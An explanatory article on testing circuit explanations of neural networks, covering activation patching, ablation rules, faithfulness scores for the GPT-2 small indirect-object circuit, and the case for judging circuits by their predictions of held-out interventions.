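# Testing Circuit Explanations of Neural Networks by Predicting New Interventions

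## What is a circuit, and how is one usually tested?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by breaking down its internal computation. Their best-known kind of explanation is the circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. To test a circuit, researchers usually run it with the rest of the model disabled and check whether it reproduces the full model's score. A harder test is to use the circuit to predict what will happen when they interfere with the model in a way that nobody tried while searching for the circuit. These predictions should be correct if the circuit describes how the model works.

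### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers containing two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which read the lists and add their outputs to them. The running total at each token's position is called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and MLP blocks transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and uses them to compute the probabilities for the next token. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs during a run.

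GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, so it has 144 heads in total. It remains popular with researchers because it is tiny by today's standards.

Every component writes to the same stream, so each component's input is the sum of what all the earlier ones wrote. Each component therefore has a possible connection to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 of these connections in GPT-2 small. If the heads and MLP blocks are the nodes of a graph and the connections are its edges, a circuit is a smaller graph inside it that still leads from the input to the output.

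A circuit in this sense can't be run until someone specifies what replaces the inputs it leaves out, as Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. If a component normally takes input from forty others and the circuit keeps three of those connections, something has to replace the input from the other thirty-seven. Any test of a circuit therefore needs a rule for choosing the replacements, and the result depends on that rule.

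### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced by hand how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). An IOI prompt introduces two people and then repeats one of them, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the same task and model as its test case.

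A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, implement this procedure.

| Class of head | Number | Role on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John" as one that follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeated name |
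| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and produce the same signal by this other route |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 4 | Pass the signal to the final token, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the final token and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
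| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the regular name movers are out of action |

The evidence for these roles varies in strength. It is good for the name movers, which on average direct more than half of their attention to the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what these heads would write if they attended fully to a name, and that name's logit was among the five highest in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, Wang and colleagues list several checks that they skipped for lack of time.

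The claim has two limits. Each node in this circuit is a head at a particular token position, so the 26 heads make up only 1.1% of all head-and-position pairs. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks intact. When they did disable all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the IOI circuit explains the role of the attention heads but depends on MLP blocks it does not explain.

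### Activation patching and ablation

A head's attention pattern may suggest what the head does, but it can't establish it. Neither can a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read some fact from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a probe to an apparatus that works out which letters somebody threw into a pond from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of that information. To show that a part matters for the output, researchers have to change it and see what happens. An intervention is a deliberate change to the model's activations while it runs, with everything downstream recomputed as usual.

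The basic technique is activation patching. On the IOI task it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the ordinary prompt ("…John gave a drink to") and record its score.
2. Run it on a second prompt that differs in one respect ("…Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John") and save the activations.
3. Run the ordinary prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen head with its saved output from step 2.
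4. Compare the new score with the score from step 1.

A large change in step 4 means that the head carries some of what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction "noising", since it puts wrong information into a good run. "Denoising" goes the other way and puts the good activation into the run on the second prompt. The two methods can give different results. Suppose either of two heads can do a job alone. Noising one changes nothing, because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. If the job needs both heads, noising either one disrupts the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

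Patching one head at a time also misses components in practice. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched each head of GPT-2 small in turn on IOI prompts and detected only one of the three name movers with the logit-based score described below. Wang and colleagues had needed a finer method, path patching, which confines the change to the route between two chosen components.

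An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's normal signal and puts a replacement value in its place (Wang and colleagues call it a "knockout"). The literature has three common replacement rules:

- **Zero.** The component puts out nothing. This is simple but arbitrary, since later components may depend on its usual average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it.
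- **Mean.** The component puts out its average activation over some reference set of prompts. This erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant.
- **Resampling.** The component puts out its activation from another prompt, as in step 3 above. The value is at least one that the model really produces.

The choice of reference set affects which information an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over prompts with three unrelated names. A name always occurs twice in IOI prompts, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. They averaged within each template to preserve information about the grammar. Resampling also depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from "Joe Biden is the leader of" into "Angela Merkel is the leader of". This reveals the parts that distinguish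 Merkel from Biden, but not the parts that make the answer a country, since the model needs those for both prompts.

The size of an ablation's effect means little without knowing the replacement rule, which sometimes even changes which parts appear important. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested their search program on two tiny transformers with a known algorithm built in. The program recovered the built-in circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used resampled activations.

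### The logit difference, and what "effect" means

The usual score for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer (here "Mary") minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer ("John"). GPT-2 small averages 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The subtraction cancels anything that raises the logits of all names equally, so the score doesn't measure the parts of the model that only establish that a name should come next.

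Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability for another reason. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are an almost linear function of the stream, so a head that contributes +1 to the logit difference contributes about +1 regardless of what the other components add. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can mislead, however, because it can rise when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't rise.

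The effect of an intervention is the metric after it minus the metric before it, so a drop is a negative effect. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from prompts in which the two names had swapped places in the first clause, and patched them into the ordinary run. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, an effect of −4.54, and the model now preferred "John". Published work often drops the sign and ranks components by the absolute size of the change. That is reasonable enough for finding a circuit, but a forecast should include the sign, because a prediction of a "large" effect leaves open whether the model will get better or worse.

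### Running the circuit alone

The usual test is faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is replaced. In Hanna and colleagues' version, connections inside the circuit carry their current values and all others carry values from a corrupted prompt. The great majority of the model's activations are then typically wrong, but the model should still do the task if the circuit is right.

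Wang and colleagues simply took the gap between the two average logit differences. The full model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept about 3.10, or 87% of the original. Later work mostly uses a normalised score. In the form given by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a public benchmark for interpretability methods, it is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

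where m is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the model exactly. The 87% for IOI has no baseline subtracted, so it equals the normalised score only if the fully ablated model favours neither name.

Wang and colleagues added two criteria. A circuit is complete if it and the full model score similarly no matter which of the circuit's parts are removed from both. It is minimal if, for each part, there is some set of other parts such that, once they are removed, removing that part too clearly changes the circuit's score.

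Tracing the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work, much of which programs now do by estimating how much each connection matters. ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works backwards, replacing one connection at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the output shifts by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. This takes a separate run of the model for every connection. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in each connection's activation by the gradient, or how fast the score moves for a small change there. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every connection, and the program keeps the highest-ranked ones. The estimates are rough, and on one small task they accounted for only about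 a quarter of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). EAP-IG, by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, so that it doesn't miss a connection whose gradient is near zero at the clean input.

Mueller and colleagues compared these methods and others by building circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and measuring how far the faithfulness curve was from 1. EAP-IG did best on average. On IOI, the field's most popular task, its circuits in GPT-2 small had a distance of 0.03, where 0 is perfect and random circuits get 0.75. By this measure, programs can already find nearly perfect circuits for that task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition that used the same scores, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses the distance measure.

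### Held-out prompts and held-out interventions

A method can overfit to the examples its designers tuned it on, so careful evaluations test it on something not used in tuning. In work on circuits, "held-out" can mean two different things.

A held-out test of a circuit usually means testing it on new prompts. Mueller and colleagues provide separate sets of prompts for finding circuits, tuning them and testing them publicly, and they keep another test set private. The private IOI prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test sets. But the rule that pairs each prompt with its corrupted counterpart stays the same, and so does the intervention, which replaces everything outside the circuit. A good score shows that the circuit doesn't depend on particular names. One of the statistical tests by Shi and colleagues also varies the prompts. It checks whether the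 circuit and the model outscore each other equally often on random prompts from the task, and the IOI circuit fails it.

An intervention can also be held out, meaning that nobody used its result to find, tune or select the circuit. For example, before ablating one S-inhibition head and one induction head together on the same IOI prompts, a researcher could write down which way the logit difference will move and by how much. An explanation's predictive validity is how well it predicts results like this.

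Some experiments fall in between. Wang and colleagues claimed that the model works by spotting the repeated name, so they reasoned that repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence with a second "Mary", the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. Repeating "John" instead raised it slightly, to 3.64. They predicted the direction correctly, but they didn't predict the size, and the prediction was about a change to the text. They also concede that anyone could have thought of such prompts without the circuit.

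Most published checks test a circuit on held-out prompts but not on held-out interventions, so a circuit that does well on them may still fail under a new intervention. The completeness test gave early evidence of this. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or one whole class of heads at a time, from both the IOI circuit and the full model, the two had similar logit differences. But when they searched for sets whose removal would make the two differ, they found some that left a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference.

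## Why is reproducing the original metric weak evidence?

A faithfulness score is one number, and many different explanations can produce the same number. Suppose a toy model takes three inputs and computes

y = 2a + 2b − c

A researcher who can't see the formula has run the model only with all three inputs equal to 1, and got y = 3. One account of the model is the true formula. Another is y = 3a, which gives b and c no role at all. Both reproduce the 3 exactly. They come apart when the researcher sets one input to zero and leaves the other two at 1:

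| Input set to zero | Effect on y if y = 2a + 2b − c | Effect on y if y = 3a |
|---|---|---|
| a | −2 | −3 |
| b | −2 | 0 |
| c | +1 | 0 |

For b and c, the second account predicts no change, so the direction of the change is enough to show that it is wrong. For a, both accounts predict a drop, so only the size of the drop can distinguish them.

The original measurement gives one equation, which rules out every formula pa + qb + rc whose coefficients don't add up to 3 but leaves infinitely many others. Setting a and b to zero, one at a time, then gives p and q. If the model computes a weighted sum, r must be 3 − p − q, which is −1. So the researcher can predict that setting c to zero will raise y by 1. This prediction could fail, for instance if the model multiplies some of its inputs together, so its success is evidence for the whole account.

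More prompts don't necessarily help. If a, b and c always equal each other on the prompts in the dataset (all 1, all 2, all 5), both accounts fit every prompt, including any that the researcher held back. Setting b alone to zero makes it differ from a and c, which no prompt in the dataset does. Similarly, the IOI circuit's duplicate-token heads and induction heads both respond to the repeated name, by different routes. Because every IOI prompt repeats a name, swapping in new names won't show how much each route contributes.

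The toy example is unfair to faithfulness in one respect. A circuit is made of the model's own parts, so "3a" can't be run as a circuit of this model. But real subsets of the formula can also score misleadingly. If dropped inputs are replaced with zero, keeping only a gives y = 2, and so does keeping only b, so the two circuits get the same score. Keeping a and b and dropping c gives 4, or 133% of the original. If c is instead replaced with its usual value of 1, the same circuit gives exactly 3, matching the original, although it leaves out an input that lowers the output.

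### Choosing a circuit by its score

The score used to test a circuit has often also helped to select it. ACDC is the clearest case. By the time it stops deleting connections, its circuit has already reproduced the output under the same intervention that a faithfulness test applies. EAP estimates the importance of each connection separately, so running an EAP circuit alone is a new intervention, and a good score is stronger evidence. That evidence is weaker if the researcher tries several circuit sizes and reports the one that scored best.

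The 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small have 2^32,491 possible subsets, a number with 9,781 digits. Many of those subsets don't connect the input to the output, but enough do that the number of candidate circuits is still enormous.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The argument resembles the fact that a long enough list of numbers contains some quite different selections with almost the same total. Components add their outputs together in the residual stream, so different sets of connections can produce almost the same total there. The totals don't have to match exactly, because a slightly different one still leaves the right token ahead of the others. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not that search programs often find them.

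### How many circuits fit one behaviour?

In a small enough network, researchers can check every candidate explanation, as Méloux and colleagues did in 2025 with small networks trained on toy tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that the explanations they found were generally not unique. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could support several interpretations of what it computed. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the data don't determine which explanation is right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports, from earlier work, that the number of valid explanations grows dramatically with the size of the model. This suggests that the problem is worse in language models, where nobody can list the candidates.

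In a similar experiment, researchers also tested whether interventions could distinguish between circuits with equal accuracy. They trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran its subcircuits in isolation and found several with perfect accuracy, many of which were not contained in one another. They couldn't distinguish the two best by their outputs, even when they added noise to the inputs or used inputs far outside the training range, such as 10 in place of 1.

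Interventions distinguished the subcircuits better, though some were useless. When the researchers changed neurons shared by the subcircuit and the full network, keeping to values that those neurons normally take, one subcircuit tracked the full network a little more closely than the other. With extreme values, most subcircuits passed, probably because the neurons' outputs had reached their limit. When the researchers put extreme values into neurons outside the subcircuits, every subcircuit failed. Swapping a whole subcircuit, or everything around it, between runs on two different inputs separated the subcircuits most clearly and favoured the same one as before. However, versions of that subcircuit with the same neurons but different connections all got identical scores. These ties show that an intervention only helps to choose between two explanations if they predict different results for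 it, but one tiny network isn't enough to tell how common such ties are.

For language models the evidence is less direct, since researchers can only compare the circuits that their programs return. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how much those circuits vary. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model is given a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should continue with a number above 73.

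They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and reran the whole search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no shared connections score 0. The average overlap was 0.56 with the resampled prompts and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts instead.

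Not all of this counts against faithfulness, because many of these circuits were bad. On average, the circuits from the redrawn datasets gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts, and poor circuits can be expected to differ from each other. Méloux and colleagues provide a better case with the instruction-tuned Llama model on Greater-Than, where they kept the task fixed and changed the search settings. Six of the seven settings gave circuits with almost the same error, 19% or 20%. But those circuits had between 10 and 28 connections, and the overlap between the smallest and the largest was only 0.086, which works out to three shared connections. Error alone gives no reason to prefer one of these two circuits over the other.

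Still, two circuits with different structures can amount to the same explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* interprets its own results this way. When its experiments varied the inputs in a controlled way, the search returned structurally different circuits that were functionally interchangeable. If two circuits give the same predictions for every intervention anyone cares about, the choice between them hardly matters. Méloux and colleagues' overlap figures also count every connection equally, and they acknowledge that the circuits may share a stable core while the other connections vary. Non-uniqueness is a problem when circuits with the same score give different predictions, as the two formulas in the toy example do, and comparing the circuits' connections can't show whether that is the case.

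Some ties are simpler, with one circuit sitting inside the other. Shi and colleagues ran a set of statistical tests on six published circuits. Two came from synthetic models whose circuits the designers had built in by hand. The other four were IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring (predicting the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function) and induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text). Besides the test of how often circuit and model outscore each other, they used two more strict tests:

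- **Independence.** Remove the circuit and run what remains. If the circuit did all the work, the score of the remainder should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Add a random path to the circuit and measure how much it matters to remove one of the new connections. Every connection in the original circuit should matter more than these presumably useless ones usually do.

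The synthetic circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the Docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits, the only two from GPT-2 small, failed all three.

Shi and colleagues then deleted connections from the circuits, starting with those that seemed to matter least. They could delete about half of the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% of the IOI circuit, without making it less faithful. So the faithfulness score gives no reason to prefer the published Greater-Than circuit to one about half its size. The two circuits imply different things about the deleted connections, which researchers could test by intervening on those connections in the full model.

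### The score changes with the replacement rule

The same circuit can get different scores depending on how researchers test it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices that researchers make whenever they test a circuit by ablation. These include whether to replace whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and whether to do it at every token position. They compared seven well-known papers and found that no two made all the same choices.

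Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole components at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they replaced connections instead of components, and lower ones when they used resampling or ablated every position. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name. The version that replaces connections at specific positions comes closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the model, and its median score was well above 100%.

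The result also depends on how the percentage is calculated. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. On a few extreme prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference. This can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, so these outliers are less alarming than they sound. But the percentage also varied a lot among ordinary prompts, and a circuit can average near 100% while overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others.

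Miller and colleagues traced one such dependence to its cause by re-examining the two tiny transformers on which ACDC had done well with zero ablation and poorly with resampling. One of these transformers computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". It has a connection that carries only each token's position. The fifth token has the same position in every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt doesn't affect the model, but setting it to zero removes the position information. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, ACDC and two other search methods all recovered it perfectly.

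So the replacement rule is part of the question. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include whatever decides that a name comes next, and mean ablation if that decision is taken for granted. On this view, a circuit can acceptably score 87% under one rule and 110% under another, as long as each score is reported with its rule. However, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons. Testing a circuit under one rule gives researchers little reason to trust it under another. For the same reason, a forecast about an ablation is incomplete unless it states the replacement rule.

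### When the score prefers the worse circuit

The score can also rank two circuits in the wrong order. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens.

They gave each circuit two scores. The first was a standard faithfulness score based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's. The second, Q, was the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, they counted any year that was late enough. They always measured Q with resampling, whatever replacement rule they used for the faithfulness score. They then compared pairs of circuits of the same size, so neither circuit had an advantage from keeping more of the model. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the lower Q has the better faithfulness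 score.

They used four tasks with published circuits (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and one on completing acronyms) and ten small synthetic models with known circuits. In the first experiment, they made the candidates without a search program, by removing some parts of the known circuit and adding the same number from outside it. The edits ranged from a single part to 75% of the circuit. Under resampling, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four published tasks. Under zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of the Greater-Than pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. On one synthetic task, zero ablation ranked an edited circuit above the better, built-in one in 71.7% of comparisons.

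In the second experiment, Geng and colleagues used real search programs: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns by optimisation which connections to keep. They ran each program 30 times per task and compared circuits that came from the same program. The table gives their results for the four published tasks. The first figure in each cell is the share of pairs that the score misranked, and the figure in brackets is how many percentage points of Q the preferred circuit lost, on average, in those pairs.

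| Program | Score uses resampling | Score uses mean ablation | Score uses zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The last two columns partly repeat the lesson from Miller and colleagues. Q always uses resampling, so a score that uses zeros measures something somewhat different, and some disagreement between the two is expected. The resampling column is the fairer test, and its misranking rates range from 13.2% to 24.4%.

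Those rates make the losses seem larger than they are. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap in Q for this experiment, so near-ties count as misrankings. They tested each circuit on 100 prompts with three different sources of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 0.9 to 2 points is about three to six answers out of 300. The two scores also measure different things, since a circuit can get closer to the model's probabilities overall and still change its top answer on a few borderline prompts. But in the first experiment, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling on the published tasks involved larger losses, of at least 5 points.

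Switching to another score didn't solve the problem. On the published tasks under resampling, with the four programs pooled, the score based on the KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, the one based on the logit difference 16.4%, and the one based on the difference in probability 17.6%. Sometimes all three ranked the same wrong circuit higher.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. During a faithfulness test, many of the inputs to a circuit's parts are replacements, so a head may receive a combination of inputs that would never occur in a normal run. One circuit may perform better than another under these conditions for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works.

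To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the preferred circuit was worse by at least half a point and the score made the same mistake on two separate sets of prompts. For each pair they did the following:

1. They ran the full model on the prompt and saved its activations.
2. They picked a random group of connections to restore. Wherever either circuit left one of these out, they fed in the true signal from the full model instead of the replacement.
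3. They computed the faithfulness scores again, without changing either circuit, and checked whether the score now preferred the better one.
4. If it did, they checked the same restoration on the held-out prompts.

This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that had arisen under resampling. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the missing inputs to a single component.

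That is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they are the whole cause. Geng and colleagues allowed up to 50 random attempts per pair, which gave a reversal many chances to appear, although each reversal also had to hold on the held-out prompts. They also acknowledge that a restored signal may give a circuit information it could never have computed itself, so they propose the restoration as a diagnosis rather than a better score.

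Q is also a limited test. It uses held-out prompts, but the intervention is still the usual one of replacing everything outside the circuit. When Geng and colleagues call one circuit better, they mean that it reproduces more of the model's answers under resampling, and they acknowledge that a circuit could do this without containing the model's actual mechanism. The experiment did not test whether the circuits predict the effects of an intervention that played no part in finding them, so the circuit with the higher Q might predict those effects less accurately. The result is still a problem for faithfulness, which is supposed to be good at measuring how well a circuit reproduces the model's answers.

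### What faithfulness is still good for

The score is still good for detecting circuits that leave out parts the model needs, as the first experiment by Geng and colleagues shows. The published IOI circuit gave the model's answer on 99% of new prompts under resampling. The average fell to 66% when they swapped 20% of the circuit's connections for others, and to 48% when they swapped 75%.

Published circuits also do much better than chance. Shi and colleagues compared them with random circuits of various sizes and found that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% as many connections as the whole model. A random circuit of that size keeps most of what the model needs but usually misses something important. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits may still contain unnecessary connections, as the minimality test showed.

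A bad score is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, though the replacement rule can make a bad score misleading too. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the published Docstring circuit gave the model's answer on only 34% of prompts. Its discoverers had tested it in the opposite direction, by patching activations from the ordinary prompt into a run on a corrupted one. Before rejecting a circuit for a low score, it is worth checking whether anyone claimed it would work under the replacement rule used.

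Faithfulness also takes little compute to measure, because running a circuit alone requires only one modified run per prompt, however many parts the circuit has. By comparison, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs, so ablating every pair would take 325 modified runs per prompt. Faithfulness also gives a single number for any circuit, so benchmarks such as MIB can use it to compare many search methods. It makes sense to discard the circuits that fail this test first, then look for interventions on which the remaining circuits give different predictions, and run the more compute-intensive experiments on those interventions.

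## How does compressing a model differ from explaining it?

A circuit that passes a faithfulness test is a compression of the model, a shorter description that reproduces chosen outputs within some tolerance. The parts and connections of a mechanistic explanation must also correspond to the model's own, so that changing a part of the explanation predicts the effect of changing its counterpart in the model. Theories of causal abstraction make "correspond" precise. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. The usual score for a circuit measures only behavioural faithfulness.

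### Each without the other

Engineers often compress a model by distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large one. A student with 6 layers might give almost the same next-token probabilities as its 12-layer teacher. But its training didn't require it to compute them by the same steps, so it may have no counterpart to the teacher's ninth layer, and ablating its heads might not help predict what happens when the teacher's are ablated. A lookup table is a more extreme case. A table of GPT-2 small's answers to twenty IOI prompts reproduces those answers perfectly and is far shorter than the model's 124 million weights, but it has no internal parts to change.

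A description can also correspond to a model without compressing it. A complete list of GPT-2 small's weights, with the rules for combining them, matches the model part by part and correctly predicts the effect of every intervention, because it is the model. But it is no shorter than the model, and nobody would learn much from reading it. A partial explanation may predict the effect of an intervention without reproducing any of the model's outputs. Someone who knew only that the S-inhibition heads steer the model away from the repeated name couldn't generate the model's answers, but could predict that swapping the heads' signal would make the model favour the wrong name.

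### A circuit with no path from input to output

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, found that a circuit can go wrong in the way a student model can, even though it consists of the model's own parts. The model was flyvis, a simulation of part of a fruit fly's visual system. Its wiring follows a map of the fly's real neurons, and its designers trained it to estimate motion in short films. It has 64 cell types and 604 adjustable connections between types. Light enters at the photoreceptors, and a decoder turns the activity of some of the other cells into an estimate of motion.

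Dhawan used eight clips of moving stripes to search for small sets of connections that could do this alone. A set reproduced a clip if its estimate of the direction was within 45° of the full model's and the strength of its estimate was between half and twice the full model's. There was also a limit on overall activity. A set passed if it reproduced at least six of the eight clips. Dhawan ran the search, which added one connection at a time, twice on each of ten trained versions of flyvis. Of the 20 searches, 16 found a set that passed, and the median size was only 4.5 connections.

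But only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from a photoreceptor to the decoder. In the other 13, signals from the photoreceptors could not have reached the decoder through the circuit.

The information came from the replacement values. Dhawan had replaced the current in each connection outside the circuit with that connection's average over time, taken from the full model's run on the same clip. This average is constant within a clip but differs between clips. Suppose a connection averages 0.8 when the stripes move right and 0.2 when they move left. Using 0.8 during the rightward clip then supplies the direction that the circuit is supposed to compute. With four or five connections kept, about 600 others can supply information from the full model in this way. The decoder's estimate was also averaged over time, so the averages probably preserved much of the information required for the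 test.

Mean ablation doesn't have to leak like this. Wang and colleagues took their averages from other prompts, so the replacement values didn't reveal the right name. Their method and the leaky one in flyvis could both be called "mean ablation", which is a good reason to report where an average comes from.

When Dhawan used zeros instead, no set of up to 60 connections passed in any of the ten versions. Adding connections in order of their true individual effects took a median of 320 out of 604 to pass. This doesn't prove that flyvis has no small circuit for the task, because zeros can themselves disrupt a network, and a search that adds one connection at a time can miss good combinations. A better rule would take the averages from other clips. Dhawan used that rule to measure the effects of single connections but did not report a new circuit search with it.

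The leak was much less visible in those single-connection tests. For the main behaviour, about 16 of the 20 most important connections were the same whether the averages came from the same clip or from other clips. Replacing one connection leaves 603 others working normally, so one leaked value makes little difference. A faithfulness test replaces nearly everything, so it is especially vulnerable to a leak.

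A badly chosen output can have a similar effect. Dhawan also tried a score that required a set only to exceed 80% of the full model's output on a single clip, with no upper limit. Sets of two to eight connections passed, but they reproduced at most two of the eight clips. Removing most of the network had sometimes amplified the output, in some tests to more than a thousand times its normal size.

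### Retraining a model to shrink its circuit

Searches like these leave the model as it is. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, instead retrains the model so that a smaller circuit is enough. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Cut the weakest of them (30% at first), so that they carry values from a corrupted prompt.
3. Train a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, until the output through the remaining connections is close to the original model's next-token probabilities.
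4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts other text, has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar ran this on four tasks in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unmodified model, on average by a factor of 8.1. In Google's Gemma-3-1B, 3 of 3,537 connections were enough to complete docstrings with 97% accuracy. The same procedure without step 3 gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so the reduction comes mainly from changing the weights, not from a better search.

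Small circuits allow tests that would take far too long on circuits with hundreds of connections. Senthil Kumar tried every possible subset of the connections in 19 small circuits, and showed that 11 of them contained no smaller subset that still did the task.

Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the small circuit describes the adapted model, but offers several reasons to think it also describes the original. The circuit gives the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. However, the training was designed to match the original's outputs, so a distilled student could do equally well. Nearly all the connections in the small circuits also appear in the larger circuits found without retraining, which is more informative. The retraining apparently concentrated the task on connections that already mattered. Still, it changed the weights, so the same connection may now carry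 a different signal.

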